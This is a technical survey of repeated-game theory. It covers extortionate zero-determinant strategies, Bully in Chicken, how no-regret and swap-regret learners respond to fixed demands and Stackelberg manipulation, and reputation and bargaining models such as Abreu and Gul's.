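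Row's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating: $p_1$ after both players cooperated, $p_2$ after only Row did, $p_3$ after only Column did, and $p_4$ after neither did. Let $v_1$ to $v_4$ be the shares of rounds that end in each of these outcomes over a long game. Row cooperates in a share $v_1 + v_2$ of all rounds. But Row chooses each move by looking at the round before, so this share must also equal $p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + p_3v_3 + p_4v_4$. Subtracting one from the other gives

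$$(p_1 - 1)\,v_1 + (p_2 - 1)\,v_2 + p_3 v_3 + p_4 v_4 = 0.$$

Column's behaviour affects how often each outcome occurs, but this equation holds whatever Column does. Press and Dyson derive the result from a determinant that Row's choice of probabilities sets to zero, so they call these zero-determinant strategies.

Row can now choose its four probabilities to suit itself. Suppose the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Row wants its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times Column's. This multiple is called the extortion factor, $\chi$. The last column of this table shows how far each outcome departs from the ratio Row wants.

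| Last round | Row's gain | Column's gain | Row's gain − 3 × Column's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Only Row cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only Column cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Row sets the four coefficients in the equation equal to these numbers multiplied by a small positive constant $\phi$. That gives $p_1 = 1 - 4\phi$, $p_2 = 1 - 13\phi$, $p_3 = 7\phi$ and $p_4 = 0$. By the equation, the last column then averages zero over the game, so Row's average gain is exactly three times Column's. The only restriction is that $p_1$ to $p_4$ must be probabilities, so $\phi$ can be at most 1/13.

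Press and Dyson take half that value, 1/26. Row then cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and never after mutual defection. If Column always cooperates, the share $a$ of rounds in which Row cooperates too must satisfy

$$a = \tfrac{11}{13}\,a + \tfrac{7}{26}\,(1-a),$$

so $a = 7/11$. Row averages $3 \times 7/11 + 5 \times 4/11 = 41/11$, or about 3.73, and Column averages $3 \times 7/11 = 21/11$, or about 1.91. These are the figures in the paper. The gains are 2.73 and 0.91, which are in the ratio of three to one.

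| Column's behaviour | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Tosses a coin each round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

Column can't improve its own payoff without improving Row's three times as much. Shulman (2012) points out in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Column can always bring both players down to 1 by defecting, which satisfies the ratio for any factor because both gains are zero. The constant $\phi$ doesn't change the payoffs in the table. Shulman gives a harsher version with $\phi$ at its maximum, in which Row never cooperates after Column has defected. A partner that always cooperates still gets 1.91 against it.

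A greedier demand leaves Column with less reason to cooperate. If Column cooperates fully, the averages for any factor are

$$s_{\text{Row}} = \frac{2 + 13\chi}{2 + 3\chi}, \qquad s_{\text{Column}} = \frac{12 + 3\chi}{2 + 3\chi}.$$

As $\chi$ grows, Row's average approaches 4.33 and Column's approaches 1, the payoff it could get by defecting. At $\chi = 1$ both get 3, and with $\phi = 1/5$ the four probabilities become 1, 0, 1 and 0, which is tit-for-tat. Godfather in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore the member of this family that treats both players equally.

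The method doesn't have to favour the player who uses it. Shulman describes a strategy by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin that measures payoffs against mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. With a factor of two, a player using it falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 by twice as much as its partner. Row can also fix Column's payoff. If Row cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes, Column averages 2 whatever it does. Press and Dyson show that Row can set Column's payoff anywhere from 1 to 3 but can't fix its own. Two players who know the method could agree to set each other's payoff at 3, and neither could then gain by defecting.

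### Accepting or refusing

Press and Dyson expect extortion to work on what they call an evolutionary player, one that adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering what the other player is trying to do. In the discussion *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (2012), the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak object to the name because evolution needs a population and a single player only adapts. This report calls such a player a follower.

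Press and Dyson simulated a partner that adapted in small steps, each raising its own score, against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In every run the partner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 while the extortioner scored 3.94. They have no proof that this always happens. The result also depends on the payoffs. If mutual defection gave more than 2.5 points and the other payoffs stayed the same, a partner that always defected would lower its own score by taking a small first step towards cooperation.

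The simulated partner also has an advantage over a Q-learner because it adjusts its whole strategy based on the long-run average it will earn. A memoryless Q-learner would probably have the same trouble with extortion as with Godfather, since defecting still earns more within each round and the reward for cooperating comes later.

A longer memory would not help Column escape the ratio. Row looks only at the last round, so a plan based on the last thousand rounds affects Row in the same way as some plan based on just one. Changing plans quickly doesn't help either.

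Knowing that Row can also change its strategy might help Column. Press and Dyson liken Column's position to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. With a factor of 3, Column can accept 1.91 a round, or defect and hold both players at 1 in the hope of a better offer. By refusing, Column loses 0.91 a round and Row loses 2.73. If Row then lowers the factor to 1, Column gets 3 a round, which is 1.09 more than under the original offer. Column would make up the losses from ten rounds of refusal within nine rounds of even sharing.

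Refusing makes sense for Column only if Row is watching and willing to change its strategy. If Row has left a fixed strategy running and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", Column's refusal lowers its own payoff by 0.91 a round and gains it nothing in return. Bully's partner in Chicken faces a similar choice, except that giving way to Bully earns it no more than its security level.

### Beyond the prisoner's dilemma

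*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) shows which relations between the two payoffs one player can enforce in games with any finite number of actions. To extort with a factor of 3, Row must make three times Column's gain minus Row's gain average zero. Row needs one way of playing that keeps this difference at zero or above in every round, whatever Column does, and another that keeps it at zero or below. Row can then reach that average by shifting between the two in response to what Column does. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the first way and defecting is the second.

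Chicken also passes this test, with gains measured from the security level of 1.5. The number is 3 or 6 when Row yields and −2 or −1 when Row goes straight. One strategy that works is to yield with probability 5/8 after both players yielded, 1/4 after only one did, and 1/8 after a crash. Against a partner that always yields, Row gets 3.3 and the partner gets 2.1, so Row gains three times as much over 1.5. Against a partner that always goes straight, Row gets 1.07 and the partner gets 1.36, so Row also falls three times as far below 1.5.

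Battle of the Sexes fails the test because Column can pick the other concert, which puts both players 1.2 below their security levels. Row would need to lose three times as much as Column to keep the ratio, and no mixture of Row's two actions can achieve that.

The next table gives Row's payoff and then Column's for each of the three kinds of insistence, assuming that Column is patient and finds its best reply.

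| Game | Bully | Godfather | Extortion with factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3.73, 1.91 |
| Chicken | 3.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 | 3.3, 2.1 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 3, 2 | 3, 2 if Row targets Bach | not enforceable |

Bully plays one action regardless of history, so it can only get the payoff from Column's best reply to that action. Godfather chooses an outcome, even or uneven, and punishes Column for departing from it. An extortioner lets Column cooperate as much as it likes, but ensures that its own gain is always three times Column's.

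Dimou and McAvoy also prove that a longer memory does not let Row enforce any more of these relations. Row can enforce anything that a strategy of any complexity can by switching between two fixed ways of playing, based only on Column's last action and the probabilities with which Row chose its own last move. The worst payoff Row can impose on Column with certainty is Column's security level, which also limits Godfather's punishments.

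Row needs enough rounds to correct departures from the ratio, so the game must be likely enough to continue after each round. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the formula in Dimou and McAvoy gives a minimum continuation probability of 7/9 for a factor of 2, 9/13 for a factor of 3, and 13/21 for a factor of 5. The minimum falls as Row gets greedier. For a factor of 1 it is 1, so tit-for-tat guarantees equal payoffs only if the game never ends.

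Fair play is still possible in games that might end. An enforced ratio must hold even against a partner that acts against its own interest, while Godfather only has to make cooperation in the partner's interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, it does so whenever the chance of another round is at least 2/3. Below that, the partner does better by alternating between defecting and cooperating.

When the players' positions differ, an equal split of the payoffs can differ from a fair one. In an example from Dimou and McAvoy, each player can give up 1 point to help the other. Row's help is worth 3 points to Column, and Column's help is worth 2 to Row, so if both always help, Row gets 1 and Column gets 2. Row can force equal payoffs if the chance of another round is at least 3/4, but Column can't force them at all. Dimou and McAvoy regard a split as fair if it has the same ratio as the payoffs when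 both always help, which here is one to two. Row can enforce that split only in a game that never ends.

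## Which learning rules reward insistence

The case for insisting on a demand rests on four premises:

1. The learner treats its partner's play as fixed.
2. Against a fixed demand, yielding pays more than holding out.
3. The learner adapts before its partner does.
4. The partner then earns more than it would at the fair outcome.

All four hold when Bully plays Chicken against a Q-learner. Some fail with other learners or in other games, but the learner isn't always better off as a result.

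### Regret and the partner's reactions

Many learning algorithms try to keep their regret low. Regret is how much more the best fixed choice would have earned against the moves the partner actually made. If the learner plays $b_t$ and its partner plays $a_t$ in round $t$, and $u(b,a)$ is the learner's payoff, its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(b, a_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(b_t, a_t).$$

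The partner's moves are the same in both sums, so the formula assumes that the partner would have played the same way whatever the learner did. Policy regret drops that assumption:

$$\max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(b, a_t(b)) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(b_t, a_t).$$

Here $a_t(b)$ is the move the partner would have made in round $t$ if the learner had played $b$ from the start. Crandall calls this quantity disappointment and lets $b$ be either a single action or a whole strategy.

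The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Crandall illustrates this with 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, played against tit-for-tat. Mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, and mutual defection gives each 0.2.

| Learner's play | Average payoff | Average regret | Average policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always defects | 0.24 | 0 | 0.36 |

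Against tit-for-tat, the player that always defects scores 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other nineteen. It has no regret, because tit-for-tat defected in those nineteen rounds and cooperating with a defector scores nothing. The player that always cooperates scores far more but has high regret. Tit-for-tat cooperated with it in all 20 rounds, and defecting would have scored 1 in each if tit-for-tat had kept cooperating regardless.

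Treating the partner's play as fixed is a serious mistake against tit-for-tat but correct against Bully, whose moves don't depend on the learner's. Against Bully, external regret and policy regret are therefore equal, and always yielding makes both zero. A learner that minimized policy regret would yield to Bully just as a Q-learner does, however long its memory.

Policy regret is also hard to use as a goal. A learner can see what its partner did, but not what the partner would have done if the learner had acted differently, so it can't calculate its policy regret during play. Crandall shows that no algorithm is guaranteed to bring policy regret to zero against an unknown partner. One partner might cooperate forever only if the learner cooperates on its first move, and another only if the learner defects. The learner has to make that move before it can tell which partner it has. Ordinary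 regret is easy to calculate but can be a poor guide to payoffs. When Crandall simulated Chicken with four learning partners, algorithms with lower regret tended to earn more against only one of the four.

### What a concession would be worth

Holding out against Bully costs the learner 0.5 a round, which is worth paying only if the partner might give way. Suppose the learner goes straight for $N$ rounds. With probability $q$ the partner then agrees to mutual yielding for good, and otherwise the learner gives up and yields. With a discount factor of $\delta$, holding out is worthwhile if

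$$\delta^N \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1+3q}.$$

Holding out for ten rounds is worthwhile for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 only if its partner has at least a 62% chance of conceding. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, needs only a 4% chance.

A Q-learner doesn't make this comparison, because its estimates come from payoffs it has received. It can't value the concession until it has come across it by chance. Once it has settled on yielding, it goes straight in only 5% of rounds, so the chance that it goes straight in every round of a given run of ten is about one in ten trillion. If its partner would give way after ten crashes in a row, the Q-learner would almost never find out.

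In the prisoner's dilemma and the spectrum auction, the second premise is false even without a concession, because fighting back yields a higher payoff than giving way.

### Learning speed

A player that changes slowly can also gain from insistence, even if it isn't completely rigid. The best-known result on this comes from biology. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) studied how evolution divides the benefits between two species that help each other. According to Red Queen theory, species that evolve together do better if they evolve fast. But Bergstrom and Lachmann found that in these partnerships the slower species is likely to get a disproportionately large share, and that population structure magnifies its advantage.

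*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (2013) models a partnership between two species, each of which can be generous or selfish. A species does better by being selfish when the other is generous, but if both are selfish, the partnership brings no benefit. These incentives are like those in the game of Chicken.

In a simple model of Chicken, learning slowly can help or hurt, depending on how often the drivers yield at first. Each driver yields with some probability and gradually shifts towards whichever action currently earns more. Yielding earns more against a partner that yields less than half the time. If both drivers start out yielding 40% of the time, they both begin to yield more. The faster learner passes 50% first, and from then on the slower one does better by going straight. The slower learner ends up going straight every time and earns 3.5. If both start at 60%, they begin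 to yield less, the faster learner drops below 50% first, and the slower one ends up yielding and earns 1.5.

A very slow learner is in effect committed to its starting strategy. In Littman and Stone's Chicken, it wins if it starts out yielding less than half the time, so slowness gives no advantage when averaged evenly over all starting points. If a crash paid 0 instead of 1, the threshold would be 75%, and a very slow learner would win from three quarters of the starting points. Bully starts out going straight and never adapts, so it doesn't depend on a lucky starting point.

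Other changes to the model can reverse the result. Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* that adding a reward mechanism can move the advantage from the slower species to the faster one or back again. Unequal payoffs or numbers of partners can also do this. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* found that evolving slowly can be harmful when more than two individuals interact at once, even where it helps in pairs.

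How quickly a learning algorithm adapts can depend on its experience. Fictitious play best-responds to the partner's average past behaviour. A fictitious player whose partner has yielded for 1,000 rounds keeps going straight until the partner has gone straight 1,000 times. The Q-learner described earlier, which had grown used to a yielding partner, gave way to Bully after about 160 crashes. If these two met, the Q-learner would give way first, and the fictitious player would get Bully's payoff only because its long record of a yielding partner takes so many rounds to outweigh.

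### Comparing the demand with a fair outcome

A fixed demand can earn at most the Stackelberg value, so it is better than a fair deal only if that value is higher than the fair payoff.

| Game | Stackelberg value | Payoff to each player at an even, efficient outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3.5 | 3 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 3 | 2.5 |
| Assurance | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 |

Whether Godfather and extortioners earn more than 1 in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the opponent's learning rule, and they fail completely against one large class of learners.

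### What a fixed demand earns from a no-regret learner

An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the partner does. Fictitious play isn't no-regret, and Hartline shows that no rule without randomness is. An opponent that can predict each move can give the chosen action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The rule then earns nothing, although some fixed action would have earned at least half the maximum.

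Exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge, avoids this by choosing at random. The weight it gives to each action grows exponentially with the total payoff that action would have earned so far. Hartline gives an upper bound on its average regret of

$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}},$$

where $h$ is the highest possible payoff, $k$ is the number of actions and $n$ is the number of rounds. For Chicken over 30,000 rounds, this comes to about 0.034 a round.

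That number also limits how long the learner can resist Bully. Each crash with Bully adds 0.5 to the learner's regret, so on average it can crash in no more than 7% of rounds. Bully therefore averages at least 3.33, and this minimum approaches 3.5 as the game gets longer.

Deng and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that a leader can secure about its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The result holds in two-player games where the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning an action that some mixture of its other actions matches or beats whatever the leader does. If the leader adjusts its strategy slightly to avoid ties between the learner's best replies, each wrong reply adds at least a fixed amount to the learner's regret, so wrong replies must become rare.

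If the leader doesn't know the learner's payoffs, the time it needs to find the right commitment depends on the learning rule. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which this time grows exponentially with the number of actions against some no-regret learners, but only polynomially against others. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) cites a proof that, in some cases, a player who has to commit without knowing which kind of partner it faces can't reach its expected Stackelberg value in any equilibrium.

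With more than one learner, the guarantee can fail even if the leader knows everything. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader earns less than its Stackelberg value. That value is calculated assuming the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium, in which they randomize independently. But *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) points out that learners watching the same history can end up with correlated moves, even if they share no source of randomness. The leader can still secure a different value, calculated assuming the learners' moves may be correlated.

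No-regret learning protects a player from threats in the prisoner's dilemma. With the usual payoffs, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating in every round, so each act of cooperation adds at least 1 to the learner's regret. A no-regret learner must therefore cooperate less and less often, even against Godfather or an extortioner, and both leaders end up with no more than 1 a round. However, the learner also gets only about 1 a round against Godfather, when it could have accepted Godfather's offer of 3.

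### Learners that concede more than the Stackelberg value

Some no-regret learners can do worse than give in to a fixed demand. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose total past payoff would have been clearly lower than another's. Exponential weights is one of these. In the game below, adapted from their example, the leader chooses the row, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

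| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, which gives the leader −2. The most the leader can get by committing is 0, which is its Stackelberg value.

The leader can earn more by changing its play halfway through. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the leader plays Top for the first 500. By then, the learner would have earned a total of 50 from always playing Left, −500 from Middle and 0 from Right, so it plays Left. The leader then switches to Bottom. After 50 more rounds, the total for Left has dropped to 0, and the learner moves to Right. Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but its total is still −450 and rises by only 1 a round, so it doesn't catch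 up until the game is over. The leader collects 2 in each of the last 450 rounds and averages 0.9 overall. A real mean-based learner changes actions more gradually, which slightly lowers the leader's average.

The learner finishes with a total payoff of 0. Always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned 0, so the learner has no regret. It kept playing Right for 450 rounds because its old records made Middle look bad.

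This kind of manipulation needs a mean-based learner with at least three actions. It can't work in a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number. The leader profits by changing its behaviour at the right moment, so this isn't insistence. Hartline credits Braverman and colleagues with showing in 2018 that in auctions a seller can take a buyer's entire surplus if the buyer bids with a mean-based algorithm.

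Deng and colleagues reduce the search for the leader's best plan to steering the learner's running totals between regions, each corresponding to one of the learner's actions. They leave open how to compute the best route.

### Swap regret

The learner in that example would have noticed its error if it had examined the rounds in which it played Right separately from the rest. Swap regret does this:

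$$\max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(\pi(b_t), a_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(b_t, a_t).$$

The function $\pi$ assigns a replacement to each action, such as "whenever you played Right, play Middle instead". That replacement would have earned the learner 450 more, so its swap regret is 0.45 a round even though its ordinary regret is zero. An algorithm is no-swap-regret if its average swap regret shrinks towards zero whatever the partner does. A standard method converts any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

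Against a no-swap-regret learner, no leader can average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run, even if it changes its play over time. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, the action in each group must be close to a best response to the leader's average play in that group, or the learner would have swap regret. The leader therefore does about as well in each group as if it had committed to that average, which can't be better than the best commitment. In the example, the learner will keep playing Right only if the leader has played Top in at least about half of the rounds where the learner played Right, and then the leader averages at most about 0 in those rounds.

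Any no-regret algorithm with only two actions is also no-swap-regret. The only replacements are to play the first action always, to play the second always, or to exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two replacements, so if neither of those helps, exchanging doesn't either. This is why no-regret learners with two actions never concede more than the Stackelberg value.

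The cap applies only in the long run, and before then a small amount of regret can let the leader far exceed it. In an example based on Hartline's, the leader gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and the learner gets 0.01 if the leader plays Up and it plays Right. All other payoffs are 0. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right if the leader ever plays Up. But a learner with a remaining regret of 0.005 a round could always play Left against a leader that plays Up half the time, and the leader would then average 0.5.

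Richer games need stronger guarantees. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) introduces profile swap regret, a version of swap regret for a broader class of games, and shows that learners with no profile swap regret are safe from this kind of manipulation. In games where the players have limited budgets, learners cannot achieve low swap regret. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) instead constructs an algorithm that caps the leader's payoff at a Stackelberg value adjusted for the budget and has low regret against a leader whose strategy doesn't change.

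### Why the cap doesn't stop Bully

Low swap regret does not protect a learner from Bully in Chicken, because the Stackelberg value there is 3.5 and a player using Bully demands exactly that. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) shows that the problem affects every no-regret learner. It describes a learning algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run patterns of play that a partner can bring about against it. The partner chooses the pattern that gives it the highest payoff.

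If the learner has no weakly dominated action, the menu of every no-regret algorithm includes every pattern in which the partner plays a fixed mixture and the learner best-responds. The menu of a no-swap-regret algorithm contains only these patterns and combinations of them. All no-swap-regret algorithms therefore have the same menu, and no stricter standard of regret could shorten it. In Chicken, that menu includes Bully's outcome, in which the partner always goes straight and the learner always yields. The learner then gets 1.5, which is its security level and the least that any no-regret algorithm can get in the long run. To remove this outcome from its menu, the learner would have to keep crashing into a partner that insists on going straight, and incur regret of up to 0.5 a round.

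Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also ask which algorithms are worth choosing if the learner doesn't know its partner's payoffs. One algorithm dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the partner's payoffs are, and better for some of them. Exponential weights and related algorithms are dominated in some games, while no-swap-regret algorithms never are. An algorithm that always plays the learner's part of the learner's favourite outcome is also undominated, even though it does badly against partners that won't yield. In Chicken, that algorithm is Bully.

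A learner sometimes benefits from being manipulable. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite contract problems in which both sides earn more if the learner uses a manipulable algorithm.

### Learners that plan over the partner's reactions

A learner could instead work out how its partner will respond to each of its possible strategies and choose the best one. One way to do this is opponent shaping, in which a program learns how its own play changes what the other agent learns. Such a learner can exploit a partner that is still adapting, but is in a weak position if the partner has already committed to a strategy.

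*Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* studies this situation. The leader commits to a complete rule for the game, which may include threats, and the follower plans its best response to the whole rule. Roughly, the leader can demand any pattern of play that leaves the follower slightly more than its security level. The method puts the follower's worst rounds first and saves rewards, or "treats", for the end, so the follower always has a reason to continue.

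In a prisoner's dilemma of 300 rounds with the usual payoffs, the leader could require the follower to cooperate throughout. The leader would defect for the first 199 rounds and cooperate for the last 101, but if the follower ever defected, the leader would defect for the rest of the game. A follower that defects in every round gets 300 points in total. One that cooperates until the final round and then defects, when the leader can no longer punish it, gets 305. In that case the leader averages 4.32 points a round and the follower 1.02, although the single-round Stackelberg value is only 1. A no-regret learner would ignore the threat and defect, which would hold the leader to about 1 point a round.

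In Chicken the leader can do no better than Bully's 3.5, which the planner will accept if it believes that the demand is permanent.

The table gives the long-run results for each type of learner.

| Learner | What insistence earns in Chicken | What a partner that varies its play can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 3.5, after a delay that grows with the learner's past experience of yielding partners | More than the Stackelberg value in some games, because every move is predictable |
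| Q-learning | 3.5 less the cost of the learner's exploration (3.375 in Littman and Stone's experiment) | More than the Stackelberg value in some games, including the prisoner's dilemma |
| No-regret and mean-based | Approaches 3.5 | More than the Stackelberg value in some games in which the learner has three or more actions |
| No-swap-regret | Approaches 3.5 | No more than the Stackelberg value |
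| Planning over the partner's reactions | 3.5 if the learner believes the demand is permanent, 1 while it holds out for a concession | More than the single-round Stackelberg value in some games, such as 4.32 instead of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above |

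## When two insistent players meet

Bully had the highest average of any strategy in Littman and Stone's 2001 Chicken experiment, but it played only against learners. If both players can choose before the game starts whether to play Bully or a follower, here the memoryless Q-learner, that choice is itself a game, and the experiment's averages provide most of its payoffs. Littman and Stone reported no runs with two Bullies, but both would go straight in every round and get 1 each.

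| | Column is a follower | Column is Bully |
|---|---|---|
| **Row is a follower** | 2.452, 2.452 | 1.475, 3.375 |
| **Row is Bully** | 3.375, 1.475 | 1, 1 |

Choosing between Bully and a follower strategy is itself a game of Chicken, because each is the better response to the other. Littman and Stone describe two smart opponents in this position, each trying to convince the other that it won't back down, so both put off learning until the last possible moment.

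### A population of Bullies and followers

Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs, and whichever strategy earns more becomes more common. If a share $b$ of the population plays Bully, a Bully averages $3.375(1-b) + b$ and a follower averages $2.452(1-b) + 1.475b$. The two are equal when

$$b = \frac{3.375 - 2.452}{(3.375 - 2.452) + (1.475 - 1)} = \frac{0.923}{1.398} \approx 0.66.$$

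The population settles at about 66% Bullies. When the share is lower, Bully earns more than following and spreads. When it is higher, following earns more. At 66%, everyone averages about 1.81, roughly a quarter less than the 2.45 they would average if all were followers, even though each player who switched to Bully along the way gained by switching. In 44% of the pairs, two Bullies meet and crash in every round.

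Drivers who tossed a coin each round would average 2.25. The population does worse because memoryless followers average only 2.45 with each other, which makes following less rewarding and raises the share of Bullies. If followers remember their own last action, they average 2.87 with each other, the share of Bullies falls to about 52%, and the population average rises to about 2.15. But the loss compared with a population made up only of followers is slightly larger, at 0.72 instead of 0.65.

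These mixtures are calculated from Littman and Stone's averages, not observed. The averages leave out the early crashes a Bully needs before its partner gives way. Counting them would lower Bully's payoff and its share of the population. The calculation also assumes that players can't recognise each other and belong to a single population. If two separate groups always played each other, like buyers and sellers, the mixture would be unstable, and one group would end up as Bullies and the other as followers.

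### Why a rational partner may still give way

The followers in this population learn by trial and error. Rational partners who understand the game can also yield to an insistent player, even though an ordinary player gains nothing from endless crashes and could be bluffing. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that even a small chance that the player is not bluffing can be enough to make them yield.

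In their model, one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play one round and have seen all the earlier ones. The opponents assign positive probability to the player being a committed type, which always plays the action the player would most like to commit to (going straight, in Chicken). An ordinary player, which only wants a high payoff, can imitate this type. In any Nash equilibrium, a sufficiently patient ordinary player then averages close to its Stackelberg payoff or more, which in Chicken means about 3.5.

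The proof in Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides, depends on how often opponents can be surprised. An opponent in Chicken resists only if it thinks the player is at most 50% likely to go straight. Suppose the opponents start out believing that there is a 1% chance of a committed type. A committed type goes straight for certain, so each time the player does something the opponents thought at most 50% likely, their belief in the committed type at least doubles. After six such rounds it is at least 64%, and every later opponent yields. If $\mu$ is the initial belief and $\pi$ is the probability below which opponents resist, they can resist in at most

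$$\frac{\ln \mu}{\ln \pi}$$

rounds. An initial belief of one in a million would still allow only 19 rounds of resistance.

For a player with discount factor $\delta$, six crashes followed by permanent success are worth an average of $3.5\,\delta^6 + 1\,(1-\delta^6)$ per round. This is 3.35 if $\delta$ is 0.99 but only 2.33 if it is 0.9, so an impatient player could do better by yielding if its partners would yield too. The 1% doubt removes the equilibria in which a patient player does badly. Manea contrasts this with a game in which everyone knows that the player is an ordinary one, where a patient player's average could be anything from just above 1.5 upwards, depending on the equilibrium.

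The player also has to survive long enough to convince its opponents. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that players' actions can end some relationships early, as when a long run of poor quality drives a firm out of business. The game may then end before opponents give in. In games where the players don't move at the same time, an opponent's move can also hide what the player would have done, just as a shop can't earn a reputation for good service if nobody enters it.

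Unlike an opponent who plays only once, a long-lived partner has reason to resist for the sake of later rounds, because the insistent player might give in first. The partner can also pretend to be obstinate.

### Two players who may both be obstinate

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study this contest. Two players divide a sum of 1, and each has a small probability of being an obstinate type that always demands the same share and rejects anything less. Ordinary players begin by choosing an obstinate type to imitate. If the two demands add up to more than 1, neither player gets anything until one accepts the other's terms. Abreu and Gul show that when offers are frequent, a player that reveals itself as ordinary concedes almost at once, so the outcome depends on who gives in first.

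Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the demands, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the players' rates of impatience. In equilibrium, after any concession at the very start, player $i$ concedes at the rate

$$\lambda_i = \frac{r_j\,(1-\alpha_i)}{\alpha_i + \alpha_j - 1}.$$

At this rate, player $j$ is indifferent between waiting and conceding. Waiting delays the share $1-\alpha_i$ that $j$ would get by conceding now, but $j$ gains an extra $\alpha_i+\alpha_j-1$ if $i$ concedes first. Since only ordinary players concede, the longer a player holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate.

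Both players must become certain at the same moment that the other is obstinate. If one became certain earlier, it would have no reason to keep waiting. If player $i$ is initially obstinate with probability $z_i$, it would need time $-\ln z_i/\lambda_i$ to convince the other that it is obstinate. The player who would need longer is weaker and makes up the difference by conceding at the start with some probability.

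Chicken fits this model if each driver keeps going straight until one agrees to yield forever. The drivers' payoffs total 2 in a crash and 5 when one driver yields, so there are 3 points to divide. A driver who always goes straight demands 2.5 of them, or five sixths. The model leaves out mutual yielding, which would raise the total to 6.

The table applies Abreu and Gul's formulas to two equally patient drivers. In the last row, Driver B insists on taking turns, which would split the 3 points equally and give each driver an average of 2.5 a round. The payoffs are for ordinary drivers who imitate obstinate ones.

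| A's demand | B's demand | Chance that A, B are obstinate | Who concedes at the start | Expected payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 5/6 | 1%, 1% | nobody | 1.5, 1.5 |
| 5/6 | 5/6 | 10%, 1% | B, with probability 90% | 3.3, 1.5 |
| 5/6 | 1/2 | 1%, 1% | A, with probability 95% | 2.5, 2.45 |

The evenly matched drivers in the top row waste everything they could have gained from insisting. With a discount rate of 1% a round, they crash for about 200 rounds on average before one gives in. Each expects 1.5 overall, the same as it would get by yielding from the start. Making obstinacy rarer doesn't help them if they remain evenly matched. If one driver is more likely to be obstinate than the other, the other usually gives in immediately, and the first gets most of the gain.

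In the last row, the modest demand beats the greedy one. Driver A can get half the sum by conceding, while B can get only a sixth, so A loses three times as much by waiting. A greedy player is weaker because its partner has little to lose by holding out. As obstinacy becomes rarer in this example, the probability that A concedes at the start approaches 1.

Abreu and Gul's general result follows the same logic. If the players can imitate many obstinate types, and the chance of real obstinacy approaches zero, delay disappears and their shares become inversely proportional to their impatience. Equally patient players split the sum evenly, while a player twice as impatient as its partner gets a third. Bully in Chicken is much greedier than this because it can choose between only two fixed demands.

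Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory by adding obstinate bargainers to the game. Their subjects imitated these bargainers, as the theory predicts, although some seemed to be the opposite type and conceded in their opening demands.

### Insisting on half

Abreu and Gul's players calculate what to imitate. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) instead examines which bargainers would spread if more successful strategies became more common over time. Obstinate bargainers make the same demand of everyone, while responsive ones recognise whom they are dealing with and adapt to what that player is expected to do. When the size of the sum is certain, evolution favours obstinate players who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split.

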